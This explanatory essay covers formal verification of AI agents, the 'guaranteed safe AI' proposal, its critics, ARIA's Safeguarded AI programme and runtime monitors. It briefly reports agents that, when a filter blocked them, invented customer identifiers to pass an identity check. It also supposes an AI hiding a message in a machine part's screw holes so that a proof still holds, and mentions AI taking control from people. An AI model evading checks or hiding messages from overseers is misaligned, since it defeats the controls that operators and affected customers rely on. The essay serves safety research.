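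For those agents, software can check each action against a set of permissions. VeriGuard proves properties of a permission policy before the agent starts, then uses the policy to filter the agent's actions. Agent-C enforces rules about the order of actions while the language model writes its next request, and produces a permitted alternative when the request would break a rule. In the Agent-C paper's tests, GPT-5's compliance rose from 83.7 to 100 per cent, and its task success from 66.1 to 70.6 per cent.

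Blocking bad actions doesn't always work as well. Dantas and colleagues describe a study of customer-service agents in which the filter caught up to 94 per cent of forbidden actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5 per cent of tasks both correctly and safely. When the filter blocked one approach, the agents tried others, such as inventing customer identifiers to get past the identity check. The study used two fairly small open models and nobody has replicated it, so the figures may not apply to stronger agents. It still shows that a rule requiring only an identity check before a refund is too weak, because the software must also verify that the customer exists.

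Somebody also has to write the rules in a formal language. In one benchmark, GPT-4o, another 2024 model, translated planning problems into a formal language, and 96.1 per cent of its translations had correct syntax but only 24.8 per cent had the right meaning. Newer models may do much better. If a translation is wrong, a checker can prove that an agent obeys a rule nobody intended, as it can with a badly chosen label in PRISM.

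Some rules still require probabilities because software can't check their conditions with certainty. For example, a rule against emailing personal data depends on a detector that sometimes misses such data. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) computes an upper bound on the probability of breaking such a rule, which holds even if several detectors fail on the same messages.

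A bound of this kind covers what the agent sends, but not what happens afterwards. For example, the permission rules may correctly allow an email that tells a technician to restart a pump. Whether the restart floods a basement depends on the pump, the pipes and the technician, and none of them appear in the rules.

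## Can a model cover the open world? The guaranteed safe AI proposal

A checker would need a model of what happens after the agent sends its email to rule out the flooded basement. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes building such models for AI systems in general, including systems more intelligent than people. Its seventeen authors include the prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, as well as Sanjit Seshia, who had earlier warned that overly broad environment models produce false alarms.

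A guaranteed safe AI system, in their definition, comes with a quantitative safety guarantee that rests on three components:

- A world model describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings.
- A safety specification describes which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier provides a proof, or a bound on a probability, that the system meets the specification in the world model.

As before, the guarantee takes the form of a limit on the probability of harm in the model. The definition adds an ambitious condition, which is that the world model must cover every future effect that matters to the specification and should, where feasible, allow for more than can really happen. Those effects involve two aircraft and a few minutes of flight for a collision-avoidance system, but for a chatbot that must not cause harm, they could involve anyone who reads its answers.

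Dalrymple and colleagues accept this burden because they think testing can't support strong enough claims about safety. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. A self-driving car might cover a million miles safely, but that safety record no longer applies if other drivers then become more aggressive around such cars.

### Six levels of world model

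Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety each would provide if someone managed to build it. The last column below adds what a guarantee at each level would still depend on.

| Level | World model | Remaining assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions about the world are implicit in the training data and the code | The world resembles the training data |
| 1 | A trained simulator whose workings nobody can inspect | The simulator is right in situations nobody tested |
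| 2 | A machine-learned generator of probabilistic causal models, tested on whether it gives enough credence to models written by people | The generator also gives enough credence to the truth |
| 3 | One or more probabilistic causal models that human experts have fully audited | The experts missed nothing important |
| 4 | Models with a formal proof that they are sound abstractions of physical laws | The laws apply, and the starting conditions are right |
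| 5 | None; the specification must hold in every possible world | Nothing about the surroundings |

A probabilistic causal model gives the probability of each outcome if somebody intervenes, not just how often events occur together. ProbGuard's chain lacked this information, so it couldn't predict the effect of ProbGuard's warnings. A sound abstraction leaves out detail but includes everything the detailed system can do, as MOSAIC's boxes did for a neural network controller.

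Few useful requirements can reach Level 5. "The controller never issues 'go' while its input is 'blocked'" can hold whatever the carts do, because it concerns only inputs and outputs. "The robot never hits a cart" can't hold in every possible world, because in some a cart drives into a stationary robot.

Engineers can write a good model by hand when they know or control the surroundings, as with aircraft controllers. For anything as complex as an economy, Dalrymple and colleagues expect AI to do most of the work. A language model could write the world model as a probabilistic program, which people can read and audit. Another method is to infer a whole distribution over theories from data. If $\Pr(T\mid D)$ is the probability of theory $T$ given data $D$, then the risk of action $a$ is

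$$\Pr(harm\mid a,D)=\sum_T \Pr(T\mid D)\cdot\Pr(harm\mid a,T).$$

Exact calculation is usually intractable, so a neural network or sampling method would have to approximate it. More computing time can improve the approximation, but it can't add a theory the method has no way to express.

### People as open choices

Dalrymple and colleagues point out that an accurate model of human behaviour would amount to an artificial general intelligence, and it is doubtful that anyone could also make such a model readable. They suggest using nondeterminism instead, by listing ways a person might behave, some of which may be random.

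In the example of the agent that emails a technician about a pump, suppose the outlet pipe is blocked with probability 0.02, and restarting the pump against a blocked pipe floods the basement. The model can list two responses from the technician, "inspect the pipe first" and "restart at once", without assigning probabilities to them. In the worst case, the technician restarts the pump at once, and the basement floods with probability 0.02. The operator can work this out without knowing anything about the technician's habits.

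The engineers may also be unsure about the pipe. Suppose that, based on their data, they assign a probability of 0.9 to the theory that the risk of a blockage is 0.02, and 0.1 to the theory that it is 0.2. The average risk of a flood is then 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.038. Someone who doesn't trust those weights can require the specification to hold under both theories, and so use the higher risk of 0.2. The proposal can therefore handle known probabilities, sets of models and worst-case choices.

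A readable model of people has a drawback, though. If the list of responses includes opening the wrong valve, which always causes a flood, the worst-case risk is 1 and the verifier will reject the email. If the list omits it, the guarantee depends on technicians never opening the wrong valve.

Dalrymple and colleagues also allow different levels for different parts of one system, and would model its sensors far more rigorously than its dealings with society. The combined guarantee then depends on the weakest part that can affect harm, so a perfect model of the pump wouldn't make up for a bad list of the technician's responses.

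### What counts as a guarantee

The verifier has its own scale, from 0 to 10. Levels 1 to 5 are kinds of testing, from improvised trials to automated searches that use the system's internal states to look for failures. At levels 6 and 7, the search would cover every input if it ran forever. Level 8 adds a measure of how much remains uncovered after a finite time.

A level 9 verifier produces a sound bound, meaning that the true probability of failure in the model never exceeds it. A proof that the probability is 0 also counts. Level 10 also requires a proof short enough for people to read and check. Dalrymple and colleagues consider level 9 sufficient for formal proofs, because a person can trust a long proof after checking the few hundred lines of code that verify it.

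Ordinary value iteration can stop too early, so it falls short of level 9. Interval iteration reaches that level if the software implements it correctly. A bound with 95 per cent confidence doesn't strictly qualify, because the true risk may lie above it.

Dalrymple and colleagues want strong guarantees from levels 8 to 10, and they expected AI to make the necessary proofs easier to write. This has happened for software, as Claude's proofs for 123 libraries show. Proof-writing is therefore no longer the most doubtful part of the proposal, but making proofs easier to write does not help show that a world model is accurate.

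The specification is also hard to get right. It can use PCTL or limits on reachability probabilities, but somebody still has to define harm. Engineers can define safety for a whole car even though nobody can formally define correct object detection. Specifying that a chatbot never gives harmful advice is much harder, because whether advice does harm depends on many facts about the person who follows it. A simpler substitute, such as a list of forbidden topics, may work until a capable system finds harmful advice outside those topics.

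### How model errors accumulate

Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for the effect of an inaccurate model. Suppose a policy provably meets its specification over $n$ steps in the model, and the model is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$ at each step. Then the policy meets the specification in reality with probability at least

$$(1-\varepsilon)^n.$$

The world matches the model in the first step with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$. If it has matched so far, the probability that it matches in the next step is also at least $1-\varepsilon$. Multiplying these bounds over all the steps gives the formula. The proof applies as long as there is no mismatch.

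With $\varepsilon = 10^{-4}$ and $n = 10{,}000$, the result is about 0.37. An agent that acts once a second takes 10,000 steps in less than three hours, so a model that is right 99.99 per cent of the time can't support a strong guarantee for even three hours of its work.

The figure of 0.37 is only a lower limit, because many mismatches are harmless. For example, a cart might arrive two seconds later than the model allows while the robot is standing still. To use this in a guarantee, however, the analyst has to show which mismatches are harmless, and that requires a better model.

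As with repeated crossings, the multiplication is valid only if $\varepsilon$ bounds the chance of a mismatch regardless of what happened before. If $\varepsilon$ is only an average, the guaranteed probability in this example falls to 0, which is also what the $n\varepsilon$ bound gives.

If the verifier proves a risk of at most $p$ in the model, and not complete safety, the real risk is at most

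$$p + 1 - (1-\varepsilon)^n.$$

For $p = 0.001$ and the same $\varepsilon$ and $n$, this is about 0.63, almost all of it from model error. Reducing $p$ to one millionth would hardly change the total, so the effort should go into making the model more accurate.

To guarantee safety with probability 0.99 over 10,000 steps, $\varepsilon$ must be about $10^{-6}$. For a year of one-second steps, it must be about $3\times10^{-10}$. Showing the one-year bound from data alone, with 95 per cent confidence, would take more than nine billion observed steps without a mismatch, or about 300 years of operation for one agent. Three hundred agents could collect the data in a year, but only if their surroundings were alike and mismatches were independent across agents.

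Dalrymple and colleagues suggest deploying a system for a limited time and then shutting it down, or moving it to a safe mode, unless it passes verification again. Shorter periods make each proof easier but don't by themselves reduce the total risk, because the safety guarantees for 100 periods of 100 steps still multiply to 0.37. Engineers can reduce the risk by using new observations to correct the model between periods, which lowers $\varepsilon$ for the next one.

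### The case against

In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024) supports formal verification as one method among several but argues that when a proof relies on a world model, somebody still has to show that the model matches reality. Hatfield-Dodds would rather spend that effort asking directly what could go wrong and why.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* gives the example of a system that checks any genetic sequence and verifies that its risk of harmful uses stays below a conservative limit. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, who co-wrote the paper, had earlier proposed DNA synthesis machines that require such proofs. Hatfield-Dodds responds that this would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology, because biologists don't know what much of the genetic material in the human body does. A sequence might be harmful as part of a virus or if somebody inserts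 it into a human cell, and the model would have to cover both.

Even with complete physical laws, a prediction would also need a starting state. Whether a virus kills a patient depends on that patient's cells, and no instrument can record them all. In 2024, scientists published a map of one cubic millimetre of human brain, about a millionth of the whole, and the data filled 1.4 petabytes. A coarser description would be easier to collect, but the modeller would then have to show that the missing detail doesn't matter.

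Other harms reach their victims through people whom the model leaves out. A user may post a chatbot's answer online, put it in a speech or send it to a stranger. A genuine photograph can mislead when somebody gives it the wrong date. Treating readers' behaviour as nondeterministic doesn't help much, because if readers may do anything with an answer, almost every answer has an unacceptable worst case. To rule out some of that behaviour, the modeller needs the knowledge of people that nondeterminism was supposed to make unnecessary.

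An AI system might also exploit choices the specification leaves open. For example, it could design a machine part that provably meets every requirement on strength and size, but encode a message in the pattern of screw holes without invalidating the proof.

Finally, a proof about a design doesn't show that a particular machine follows that design. A manufacturer may have used a faulty chip, and a customer using a chatbot over the internet can't tell which program is running. Checking would require physical inspections and access to code that companies want to keep secret.

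Hatfield-Dodds also objects that neural networks with billions of parameters are far too large to verify, and that proofs which treat a computer's rounded numbers as exact are irrelevant to the real network. The proposal doesn't require anyone to verify the network, so these are weaker objections to it. The verifier can instead check each output, such as a plan or a piece of code, before anyone uses it.

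### How well the replies hold up

Dalrymple and colleagues respond to the objection about complexity in three ways. First, they say the world model should include uncertainty about itself, so that a poor model gives a weak guarantee instead of a false one. This works for uncertainties that someone has represented in the model. The engineers with two theories about the pipe calculate a higher risk than those with one. But if the real danger is a cracked wall and neither theory includes walls, the calculated risk won't rise.

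They also argue that an AI system dangerous enough to take control from people would have to carry out complicated plans reliably, which requires predicting the world well, so sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This is a good answer to anyone who believes both that the world is too chaotic to model and that AI will outmanoeuvre humanity, but it doesn't establish that people can build the model a verifier needs. The AI needs to predict the results of one plan that works, and may try several, while a safety model has to cover every plan that could do harm. The AI's knowledge may also be spread through a neural network in a form that nobody can audit.

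The most general reply from proponents of guaranteed safe AI is that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. This is an advantage because a regulator can dispute a written assumption, and a monitor can check it. Proponents cite bridge-building as one precedent. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, and better theory later cut the failure rate to below 0.4 per cent per decade.

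All of these methods rest on assumptions, but they can fail in different ways. A test drive in the rain exposes a car to wet leaves even if no engineer thought of them, whereas a model includes wet leaves only if a person or a learning program adds them. Testing relies on the future resembling the past, while a model has to include all the relevant causes. An operator therefore has good reason to use both, and Dalrymple and colleagues themselves recommend a combination of methods.

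The objections are much weaker against narrow specifications. Dalrymple and colleagues list several tasks they consider feasible soon, including computers that provably reject logins without the right credentials and synthesis machines that provably can't make *certain* pathogens. The synthesis guarantee requires a definition of the forbidden sequences and a model of the machine, but no model of the human body. It doesn't protect against a new pathogen outside the definition. Most of the disagreement is therefore about how far guarantees can extend beyond such cases, and the evidence so far favours the critics when harm depends on biology or on how people use information.

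### Safeguarded AI, from power grids to software

The largest attempt to build the necessary tools is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Dalrymple was the programme's first director. ARIA (2024) originally planned to use advanced AI to build a "gatekeeper" that would keep other AI agents within agreed limits in a particular application, such as balancing an electricity grid or optimising clinical trials.

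The programme has changed direction more than once. In late 2025, ARIA cancelled an £18 million strand to develop specialised machine learning for the gatekeeper. In the ARIA interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that each of the latest leading models had been more capable than expected, so general-purpose AI would probably soon supply many of the abilities the strand was meant to develop.

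ARIA then dropped a planned second round of applications in the physical world. It had wanted to demonstrate a safer way to offer powerful AI than an open chat service. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, this depended on the hypothesis that companies might not make high-risk AI openly available, which had since proved false. ARIA moved its main application work to cybersecurity. Dalrymple became a technical adviser, and Nora Ammann, another author of the 2024 proposal, took over as director.

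The revised plan, Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, came out in May 2026. It moves the £18 million to an open-source toolkit that AI agents can use to write models, specifications and proofs. It also drops the hope of early international agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind gatekeepers, and aims instead to make society more resilient. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

The theory work still includes world modelling, for which Ammann wants a common language that can describe systems mixing software, physical motion, chance and neural networks. The language should express uncertainty both with probabilities (Bayesian) and without them (Knightian). A specification might limit the probability of harm relative to what it would be if the system did nothing.

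ARIA's *Funded projects* listed several theory projects as active in September 2026, including SAINT at Oxford, on certifying AI agents; ULTIMATE at York, on modelling and verifying random systems; and a Birmingham project on supermartingale certificates. A supermartingale certificate is a function $V$ that assigns every state a number of at least 0 and every harmful state a number of at least 1. If the expected value of $V$ never rises from one step to the next, then the probability of ever reaching harm from state $s$ is at most $V(s)$. This follows from Ville's inequality, which also limited the gambler's winnings in a confidence sequence.

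For the robot that looks until it can see, let $V$ be 1 for *crash*, 0 for *across* and 0.01 for both waiting states. From *clear*, the expected next value is 0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0 = 0.01, and from *blocked* it is 0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.01. The value never rises on average, so the collision risk is at most 0.01 over an unlimited horizon. The method also works with infinitely many states. A neural network can search for $V$, and a small trusted program can check the result. The check still uses the model's transition probabilities.

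By October, ARIA was funding eight cybersecurity projects, ranging from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. On the funding page for *Safeguarded AI*, ARIA asks further teams for machine-checked proofs under clearly stated threat models and assumptions. The teams work in eight-week cycles, and a separate group attacks each verified system. This is a sensible test because an attacker doesn't have to respect the proof's assumptions. In HACMS, an earlier American programme, verified software withstood such attacks on real systems, including a crewed helicopter.

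The programme has made less progress on the physical world. SAILS, a project on pharmaceutical supply chains, interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, built a library of mathematical models and identified promising applications. It is now developing tools with industrial partners. The project is in the early stages of building a world model and has not produced a guarantee about whether medicines will arrive.

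ARIA's stated reasons for the move to cybersecurity were the speed of AI progress and the urgency of cyber defence, so the move does not prove that the critics were right. But software also allows the simplest model of the surroundings, because a proof can cover every input. It is harder to show that a guarantee can extend to people, bodies and economies, and that claim remains largely untested.

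### Checking the model during operation

A world model doesn't have to be right everywhere if the system can detect in time that the model is wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend a monitor that looks for signs of such errors, together with a trustworthy backup controller, since switching off the controller of a moving car would be dangerous. This extends the monitoring of assumptions described by Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry from selected conditions to the whole model. Ammann's 2026 plan includes research on checking whether incoming observations are consistent with the model.

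Suppose a monitor catches 99 per cent of mismatches before they can do harm, and the backup always reaches a safe state. In the earlier example with $\varepsilon = 10^{-4}$ and 10,000 steps, the guaranteed probability of safety rises from 0.37 to more than 0.99. The agent may still fail to finish its work, because a mismatch occurs in up to 63 per cent of runs, and the monitor nearly always stops the agent when that happens.

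A claimed detection rate of 99 per cent needs evidence, and some errors in the model take a long time to show. If the model gives each cart a 0.001 chance of speeding, one speeding cart is weak evidence against it. Five among the first 1,000 carts would be strong evidence, because five or more would occur only about four times in a thousand if the model were right, but the robot would already have met all five. A monitor that repeats the test after every cart also needs a confidence sequence, or it will eventually raise a false alarm.

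Zou (2026), in *What Today’s “World Models” Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, argues that detecting a change is only part of the task. A self-driving car that engineers validated for clear weather must detect when visibility drops and work out what this means for safe driving. A model trained only to predict may have learned that collisions are more common in fog, or that they aren't, if human drivers slow down in fog. Neither pattern determines how fast this car can safely go when fog halves the range of its cameras. Zou proposes "structural causal world models" to connect conditions like fog with the limits of safe operation, but in June 2026 had only announced the approach.

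A monitor is also limited to what its sensors record. A car can measure fog, and a robot can measure the speed of a cart it sees, but the company that runs a chatbot has no sensor for what a reader does with an answer a month later.
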